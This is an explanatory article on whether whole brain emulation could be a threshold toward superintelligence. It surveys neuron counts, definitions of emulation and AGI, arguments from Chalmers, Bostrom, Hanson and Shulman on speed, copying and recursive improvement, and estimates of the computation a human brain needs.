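# Brain simulation on digital hardware as a possible threshold toward superintelligence, and its feasibility

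## What brain simulation is, and what it would mean for it to be a threshold

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates the activity of many model neurons. Researchers build such models mainly to study how nervous systems work, and most do not copy a particular brain. Whole brain emulation is a more ambitious kind of simulation that reproduces the causal workings of a real brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. No one has emulated a human brain, but since the 1990s some writers have argued that the first working human emulation would be a turning point, soon followed by machines far more intelligent than people. Others think emulation is a distant prospect, doubt that a copied brain would think at all, or expect artificial intelligence to arrive sooner by other means.

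### Neurons, synapses and their numbers

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the textbook account of how it does so. Branches called dendrites bring signals in, and a long fibre, the axon, carries them away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike, or action potential. The spike runs down the axon to its terminals, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into a narrow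 gap. The neurotransmitters bind to receptors on the next neuron and raise or lower its voltage.

Modellers often reduce the chemistry of a synapse to a single number, the synaptic weight, which measures how strongly an incoming spike excites or inhibits the next cell. Weights change with the past activity of the cells on both sides of the synapse. New synapses also form and old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and think that learning and memory depend on them.

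Simple network models keep the spikes and the weights and drop nearly everything else. They leave out the peptides and gases that neurons release, which diffuse widely between cells, and the neuromodulators that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. They also leave out the electrical signals that some pairs of cells exchange directly through channels called gap junctions, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may do more than maintenance. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, a central unresolved question is which of these details a faithful copy needs.

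The usual figure for the human brain, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that four brains are too few for a precise estimate. Goriely reconstructed the individual counts as ranging from about 79 to 95 billion, which puts the average for men between 73 and 99 billion at 95% confidence. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same method on five elderly women and gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, so the two ranges barely overlap. Roberto Lent, whose group made that second count, still defended the familiar number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The disagreement matters little for planning an emulation, because the full range spans less than a factor of two.

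The number of synapses is less certain, with common estimates running from 10^14 to 10^15. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 by scaling up from studies of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up about 80% of the brain's volume. Some of the higher figures may come from applying the often-quoted neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, places only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum with a handful of synapses each, although a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000.

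### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A software emulator lets one computer run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's processor and memory. It does not reproduce the electronics underneath, because the machine's logic does not depend on the exact voltages. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, applied the idea to brains. In its terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

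Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes with inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because brains are probably chaotic and small initial differences would grow until the outputs diverged. They therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

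The phrase "some suitable level" relies on a large assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level at which large-scale behaviour no longer depends on the finer details. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom because lasers have such a level, but turbulent fluids have none. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to resemble turbulence in this respect.

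Writers use "simulation" in different senses, which causes confusion. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for a model that matches outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. In the wider sense of the term, a brain simulation must contain a model of a brain's neurons, which language models lack, and an emulation is the most demanding kind of brain simulation.

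The diary example also shows why the threshold claim is about emulations in particular. General intelligence has to cope with situations that no record covers, and there is little reason to expect this of a model that has only learned to match past outputs.

Even a true emulation can succeed to different degrees. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a modest success would show the basic activity of a brain, such as the slow waves of sleep or the patterns of waking. A better one would produce the full range of human behaviour and learning, though not those of a particular person. The next level would also keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. Higher levels include being able to fill a human job, being conscious, and being the same person as the original. A model with convincing sleep waves could fairly be described as a simulated human brain and still be unable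 to answer a question. The threshold claim requires at least the full range of behaviour and learning, but it does not obviously require consciousness, and it certainly does not require the copy to be the same person.

"Whole brain" is also a loose term. Zanichelli and colleagues require a model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents, but a model could meet this requirement even if those neurons behaved incorrectly.

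### Superintelligence and general intelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. An emulation of an ordinary person, running at the speed of an ordinary brain, meets neither definition. Getting from such an emulation to superintelligence requires a further step, and most of the argument is about that step.

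Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower bar: a machine that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term, in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge wherever a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Recent definitions still require human-level performance but no longer refer to the brain. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose testing ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tests measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires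 the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and converts standard human ability tests into a score on which 100% means AGI.

An accurate emulation of a well-educated adult would almost automatically be an AGI by the Hendrycks definition, provided its synapses could keep changing. Long-term memory storage counts for a tenth of the score, and an emulation with frozen synaptic weights could be fluent and knowledgeable but unable to form new lasting memories.

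### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who call human brain emulation a threshold can mean different things, and evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

People who call brain simulation a threshold may mean that an emulation would be the first machine with human-level general intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, says the route is attractive because it would achieve intelligence in software by copying the biological kind, "without necessarily understanding it". Judging this claim requires evidence about both performance and timing. The new AGI tests measure performance regardless of how a system works, so an emulation could take the same tests as an engineered AI (one that people design and train, such as a language model). Timing matters because only one system can be first. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, at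 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%, with zero for both on long-term memory storage. Those scores predate the models of 2026, but they already show engineered AI improving quickly on the scale that an emulation would have to reach the top of first. If engineered AI gets there before anyone emulates a human brain, this version of the claim is false, even if emulation later works well.

A stronger claim is that an emulation would cause rapid further growth in intelligence. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have both argued for consequences of this kind, on the grounds that software is easy to copy and run faster. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* rightly treats the speed of progress after human-level AI as separate from the hardware and neuroscience needed to get there. An emulation that took a day to do a minute of human thinking would have human-level intelligence but would speed up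 progress very little. Evidence for the stronger claim would have to show how fast an emulation runs, how much each extra copy costs, and whether many copies can do research that improves the next generation, which a high score on an intelligence test would not show.

The remaining possibility is that an emulation would be a sign that hardware or knowledge had become sufficient. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of human-level AI based on when computers would match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith sets out the basic objection, which both men recognised, that a computer also needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. In machine learning, training also takes a great deal of computation. One image-recognition network took about a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to classify a single picture. An emulation avoids the problem by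 taking its software from biology, so a working one would prove that its computer was powerful enough, though not that so much power was necessary. Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's. A design that needed less computation might therefore have been possible years earlier.

A working emulation would be surprisingly weak evidence that its builders understood intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that the builders would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts, the local rules by which those parts interact, and some understanding of how they function, but no theory of how the whole produces intelligence. Full access to a working system does not by itself provide such a theory. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a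 chip whose every operation they could observe and alter. They found interesting structure but could not produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information. Someone who had emulated a brain might similarly be able to run and copy an intelligence without knowing how to design a better one.

Evidence on sufficiency can arrive before anyone emulates a human brain. Large supercomputer simulations provide evidence about hardware, but running as many model neurons as a human brain contains shows only that the machine can run that model. Researchers can test whether a model is right in small animals, by comparing a simulated nervous system with the living one.

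Whichever meaning is intended, a human emulation needs a computer with enough processing speed, memory and internal bandwidth to run the model. It also needs a scan of an entire human brain at a resolution that captures the relevant structure, and software that turns the images into an inventory of cells, connections and their properties. It needs correct rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to signals and changes with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues also list recordings of living neurons, to set the values in those rules and to check the result. Finally, the emulation needs a body, simulated or robotic, in an environment that can provide sensory input and respond to its movements.

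## How a working emulation is supposed to lead to superintelligence

Suppose that engineers have met all of these requirements and that a faithful emulation of one capable adult is now running. It can reason, learn and hold a conversation about as well as the person whose brain they scanned, and no better. Since the 1990s several writers have given reasons for expecting much more intelligent machines to follow. Put together, their reasons run roughly like this:

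1. An emulation can do any intellectual work that the original person could do.
2. An emulation is software, so its owners can run it faster than a brain and copy it with all its skills.
3. Large numbers of fast emulations would get through far more research than people do now, including research on brains, computers and AI.
4. That research would produce a mind more intelligent than any human, either by improving emulations or by designing something new.
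5. Such a mind could design a better one, which could design a better one again, for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

The steps up to and including the boom in research only increase the amount of human-level thought. Getting a better thinker depends on that research succeeding, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### Chalmers's version

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), gives the most careful statement of the argument. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, which he considers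 conservative.

Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that there will be AI. He holds that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation would reproduce human behaviour at least approximately, and anything that did so would count as AI. So there will be AI unless something stops people from using that ability. He calls such obstacles defeaters, and they include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Some critics reply that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

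The emulation argument by itself reaches only human-level intelligence. To get to superintelligence, its proponents usually add speed, numbers or alteration. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a form of superintelligence that matches each of these. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom holds that the three forms are good at different tasks but that each could eventually produce the others. The case for emulation depends heavily on that last claim, because fast or numerous emulations are supposed to build the higher-quality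 mind.

### Running one mind faster

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed come to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, but it doesn't establish whether any computer could run a human emulation that fast.

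Small differences in speed would also add up. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10% faster than its equally skilled rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

Chalmers would not call any of this an increase in intelligence, because he stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent. By his definitions, an emulation of an average person running a million times faster than a brain is still only AI. His disagreement with Bostrom is partly verbal, but it also concerns what extra time can achieve. More time helps with a problem the person would have solved eventually, but it is much less clear that it helps with one that was beyond them.

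An older argument holds that emulated minds could design faster computers, which would in turn speed up the minds. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total time (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process short of infinite speed. Manufacturing would probably interfere much sooner. Sotala mentions the time needed to build the computers as a possible bottleneck. If each generation takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think,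 speed can never double more than twice a year.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expects emulations to run fast eventually but doubts that high speed would be worth paying for at first. People learn most of what they need for a job by watching and working with colleagues, and the first emulations would mostly have human colleagues. The physical processes they managed would also run at a pace that suits humans. Fast emulations would become more useful once communities of them ran at the same speed.

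Hanson also raises the possibility that an emulation might wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, either by going mad in some unknown way or by gradually losing the ability to learn. If so, Bostrom's emulation, running a million times faster than a human brain, could become useless within a day or so. Its owners could restart it from a backup, but it would lose whatever it had learned since then.

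### Copying a trained mind

Raising and training a skilled worker takes two or three decades. Sotala cites estimates that raising an American child costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and many 18-year-olds then need years of further training. A trained emulation is a file, so copying it costs little beyond the hardware the copy runs on, and the copy can start work immediately.

The owners could also choose the best moment to copy. People's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines owners who save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which it worked best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.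 He describes the gain as a one-time multiplier, and it involves no improvement in the mind itself.

If 1,000 copies of one trained researcher each ran at five times human speed, they would do 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 person-years of work in a calendar year. Millions of people already do research, so this would barely change the world's total. Such a group is closer to a big research institute than to a collective superintelligence, which has to outperform every existing system by a wide margin, presumably including today's large companies and scientific fields.

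Nor would 5,000 person-years have the same effect as one person working for 5,000 years. Some steps in a project have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, gives the speed-up from dividing a job among n processors when a fraction f of the job can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of the researcher's project can run in parallel, 1,000 copies speed it up by a factor of 9.9. Running every copy at five times human speed raises this to about 50, so in one year the group gets as far as a single ordinary-speed copy would in 50 years. If 99% of the work can run in parallel, the figure is about 455 years, and if only half can, it is about 10. Most of the 5,000 person-years are wasted in all three cases. Sotala also gives the standard reply to this pessimism, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more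 processors usually take on larger problems, and mainly the parallel part grows. The copies could pursue many more lines of enquiry within one investigation, even if they might not finish it much sooner.

Some work might remain out of reach for all of the copies, because they begin with the same knowledge, habits and blind spots. If the original researcher would never have had the decisive idea, 1,000 copies of her may not either. Copies diverge as their experiences differ, so this is not an absolute limit, but Hanson concedes that reduced diversity of thought could put a large family of copies at a disadvantage in trades that depend on creativity. *Superintelligence 5* explains quality superintelligence by likening its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. Chimpanzees could not do a physicist's work, however many there were and however fast they thought.

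Pooling what the copies learn would be difficult too. Bostrom lists memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds, but he excludes first-generation emulations because swapping memories requires a standard format for representing them. These emulations would have to share knowledge by talking and writing, as people do. Sotala notes that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that smaller interest groups within them can take over their goals.

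Shulman's answer to this problem is the superorganism, a group of related emulations that will each accept deletion to serve the group's aims. All the copies start with the same loyalties, and regularly replacing them with fresh copies keeps those loyalties from drifting. Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that copies that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge, so a group that keeps returning to one master copy will innovate much less. He also thought that ordinary property rights and contracts would secure most of the same benefits more cheaply. The difficulty of merging is the more serious objection here, because research depends on accumulating specialised knowledge, and replacing copies to keep them loyal discards some of it.

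There is little direct evidence on how much adding many more researchers would speed up discovery. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported an analysis of four lists of significant advances, in which advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought that the easy discoveries are made first. After that reader published a simple experiment, each later experiment had to be far more complicated. These are forum comments, and lists of great discoveries may only include a certain number per decade. But both explanations imply that results grow more slowly than the number of researchers, which weakens an argument that relies on adding more of them.

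### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's argument is mainly economic and does not depend on anyone becoming cleverer. He supposes that designing an intelligence from scratch proves harder than copying one, so human labour is still scarce and valuable when the first emulations appear.

His example is an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to cover its costs and would find its life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's computer and recovers the money from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept, another copy is worth making, so copies multiply until the wage falls to roughly that minimum. Much the same would happen even if most emulated lawyers refused to be copied, provided that a few were willing and did not conspire to keep wages up. A large share of the profession could end up as copies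 of one person.

Hanson extended this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, which he calls ems. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he predicts that competition among ems would push wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs them. According to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects at most about a thousand uploaded people to give rise to clans of billions of copies or more.

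The prediction of very fast growth follows from assuming that factories can make workers. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson models output as roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. A common way to write this is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is often taken to be about a third. If the number of workers stays fixed, each doubling of capital multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If factories can also make workers, the economy can double K and L together, which doubles output, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. The growth rate then depends on how quickly the economy can duplicate its capital and workers.

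Hanson thinks an em economy could grow very quickly. The Reason review gives his baseline as a doubling at least once a month, compared with about once every 15 years for the world economy today, and the book's website puts it at every few weeks. A monthly doubling would multiply output by 4,096 in a year, whereas at today's pace it grows by about 5%. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* quotes a further reason from the book for expecting fast growth, that an em economy would be more competitive and replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively.

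This requires emulations to arrive before engineered AI can do the same work as cheaply, and the hardware to cost less than a skilled worker earns. It also requires that enough ems be willing to copy themselves and that neither ems nor governments restrict the supply. The passage on wages explicitly states the conditions about willingness and competition. In *Book review* (2016), Bayesian Investor was least sure about a different assumption, that human-level intelligence will remain hard to understand. If researchers worked out its principles early, they could build or redesign minds directly, and the period in which ordinary human minds dominate the economy might be short or never begin.

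In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but did not find Hanson's reasoning from it rigorous. His shorter piece, Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, complained that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as his readers. Otherwise, Caplan thought, about half the book would have covered the biological humans living through the same period. This is a fair complaint about whose lives Hanson considers important. It weakens the growth prediction less, because that prediction requires ems to work, borrow and agree to be copied as people would, but does not require them to feel anything.

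A monthly doubling would also require mines, power stations and chip factories to double every month, and if one essential input could not keep up, it would hold back the rest. Emulated engineers might find ways around some of these shortages. But no economy has ever been able to manufacture skilled workers, so estimates of doubling times of weeks or months are extrapolations from theory that can't be checked against a comparable case.

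Even if Hanson is right about growth, his economy is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense of quality, because output could double every month without any worker becoming more intelligent. Hanson expects the upload era to end when human-level AI becomes cheap enough to compete, or when people understand the brain's large-scale organisation well enough to modify it substantially. He says it is particularly hard to see beyond that point. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, describes a sequence Bostrom also considers, in which emulation is the first transition and engineered AI brings a second. In both accounts, there is a gap between having many human-level minds and having the first mind that is better than human.

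### From human-level to superhuman

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding how the program works. But progress might stall afterwards, because a program that nobody understands is hard to improve.

Chalmers argues that AI will lead to AI+ if people create it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the learning process. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Emulation is similar, because past a certain point, greater accuracy makes an emulation more like the person it copies without improving its abilities. Chalmers concludes that "brain emulation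 will not on its own suffice for AI+", and that some other method would have to supplement it.

But he thinks emulation would probably lead to an extendible method before long. Emulated researchers, working quickly or in large groups, might create AI+ by other means much sooner than people could. People might also modify emulations to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from studying emulated brains to design something better.

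If emulated researchers design the better mind, the emulation has contributed labour, and the superintelligence is an engineered AI. This account is coherent, and the copying and speed arguments give it substantial support. But how much the emulation matters depends on how much work was left. If AI researchers were already close to AI+, emulated colleagues would bring it forward a little. If they were missing some basic idea, the worry about 1,000 copies of the same researcher applies again.

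Modifying the emulation directly seems less promising on inspection than it does at first. Bostrom points out that anyone with an emulation could add neurons to a chosen area of the cortex, or change how excitable the neurons there are, and see what happens. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and between species, which suggests that more processing capacity might make a mind generally more intelligent. However, those correlations come from brains whose neurons formed their connections as the animal developed, so they do not show what would happen if someone inserted a billion extra neurons into an adult mind. Shulman discusses alterations that would imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, and expects most of them to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

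But he has the best answer to the objection that nobody can improve what nobody understands. Experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education or different alterations to their software, and test them all. They would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Farmers improved crops and livestock similarly for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Unlike any psychologist so far, experimenters could also restart the same mind from exactly the same state repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

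If the effects of the different treatments follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 copies can be expected to land about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Multiplying the number of copies by a thousand therefore improves the best result by only about half. Most of the progress would have to come from repeating the selection over many generations, and it would continue only if each new template still had room for improvement. Testing also takes time. An educational method that takes five years to show its effects at human speed would take about 18 days at 100 times human speed. Sotala notes that some modifications could cause long-term problems that do not show up at first, which is a reason for long tests. This route depends on emulations being both fast and cheap because it uses up so many of them.

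It would also mean creating and deleting enormous numbers of damaged minds, if emulations have minds. Governments might forbid it or the emulations might refuse to cooperate, and either would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense. Shulman's superorganisms would accept deletion, but someone would first have to find people to emulate who held that attitude to their own survival.

Selection can produce a better mind without anyone understanding how it works. The experiments might also lead to understanding, although Jonas and Kording's failure to make sense of a microprocessor is a reason for doubt. They studied only one test case, however, and researchers with a working emulation would have a strong incentive to invent better methods. Their success would depend on the nature of intelligence. Sotala writes that there may be a compact theory of general intelligence, comparable to the theory of relativity,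 or intelligence may be a collection of special tricks that evolution accumulated one at a time. In the second case, he expects improvement to be difficult and slow, with systematic trial and error as the fallback. Shulman's reply therefore makes a good case that people could eventually improve on an emulated mind, but a much weaker case that they would do so soon.

Emulation is most likely to come first if intelligence is hard to understand, because otherwise engineers would probably design an AI before anyone finished copying a brain. But an emulation is easiest to improve if intelligence is fairly easy to understand. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that work on emulation would probably lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a brain, before it produced even a crude emulation.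 For emulation to lead quickly to superintelligence, the brain must be hard enough to understand that copying it is the fastest way to human-level intelligence, but easy enough to understand that the copy can soon be improved. This is possible, particularly if having the copy makes the brain easier to study, but none of these writers shows that it is likely.

The argument that a mind more intelligent than any human would lead to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers calls the argument's main assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more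 intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations, which Chalmers suggests as one possible mark of superintelligence. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that they would set in so early. Among humans, he says, Alan Turing's design ability was enough to produce a computer, while an average person's would have produced nothing important. One example cannot establish a general rule, and Turing built on other people's mathematics. A further difficulty arises if experimenters found the improved emulation by trial and error. They would not know why it was better, and it would be no easier to understand than the original brain, so its extra intelligence would have to compensate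 for this lack of understanding.

Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as the skilled effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He presents this as a qualitative guide, since nobody can measure either quantity. Fast and plentiful emulations would greatly increase the effort, but they wouldn't directly reduce the recalcitrance of the human brain. If that recalcitrance were high enough, even a very large number of emulated researchers could take a very long time to make people slightly more intelligent.

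## How much computation a human brain would need

Emulated researchers could be fast and plentiful only if each one used a small enough share of the world's computing power. Published estimates of what a human brain requires range from about 10^13 to more than 10^30 operations per second. Part of this range reflects ignorance about the brain, but much of it arises because they are estimates of different things.

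Engineered AI only has to match what a brain can do, while an emulation also has to calculate the brain's internal states. The 6502 microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied shows how much more computation this can take. A short program can carry out each of the chip's instructions in a few operations. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's transistors instead, so their simulation had to update states all over the chip to add two numbers.

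Most recent estimates use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith warns that using FLOP/s means assuming enough memory and internal bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, which real computers often lack. Older estimates count instructions, often in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Instructions and floating-point operations differ, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

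### Matching the brain's abilities

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec bases his estimate on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that detecting one edge or movement takes a program about 100 instructions. Matching the retina would therefore take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

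The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes a passage that scales by weight, dividing a 1,500-gram brain by 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry to get a factor of 75,000 and an estimate that again rounds to 10^14. But in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed, Moravec says he had earlier scaled the same retinal figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per gram, or per neuron, as the retina.

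Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the human brain's processing power. By that estimate, the computers that reached world-champion level had about a thirtieth of the brain's power. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov's brain was about one thirtieth efficient at chess, which would make him and the computers about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have been just as plausible.

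Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounds the result to 10^17 operations per second. The signalling rate is much too high. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for recorded human neurons, rising to averages of 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during tasks. Using 1 signal per second instead of 100 would reduce Bostrom's estimate to about 10^15 operations per second.

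An early note from the University of Manchester, *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, also reached 10^17, by assuming 10 instructions per connection. According to the note, the processing requirement "can only be guessed". It estimated that the simulation would need ten million processors at perhaps $100 each, or about a billion dollars.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from models of small brain regions, such as parts of the auditory system, to estimate that reproducing the brain's functions would take about 10^16 calculations per second. He gave a separate estimate of about 10^19 for uploading a particular person, which he thought would require simulating individual neurons and their parts.

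### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance.

Joe Carlsmith's mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and 1 to 100 FLOPs to process each arrival. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17. He argues that determining when neurons fire and modelling learning and the brain's other signals would probably not push the total beyond this range.

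The functional method generalizes Moravec's by taking a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate and scaling up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight, because researchers do not know exactly what the visual cortex does and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Moravec's starting figure of 100 instructions per detection may also be too low. Estimates based on some deep neural network models of retinal neurons are much higher, so edge and movement detection may be only part of what the retina does. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence.

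A third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, though some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in arguments of this kind.

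This limit does not apply to emulation. A computer that simulates the chemistry of a synapse may do millions of operations to compute one bit that the synapse passes on, just as Jonas and Kording's computer did many operations for each one the 6502 performed. So an estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for a detailed emulation is compatible with Landauer's principle, even though it would be far too high as an estimate of the computation needed to match the brain.

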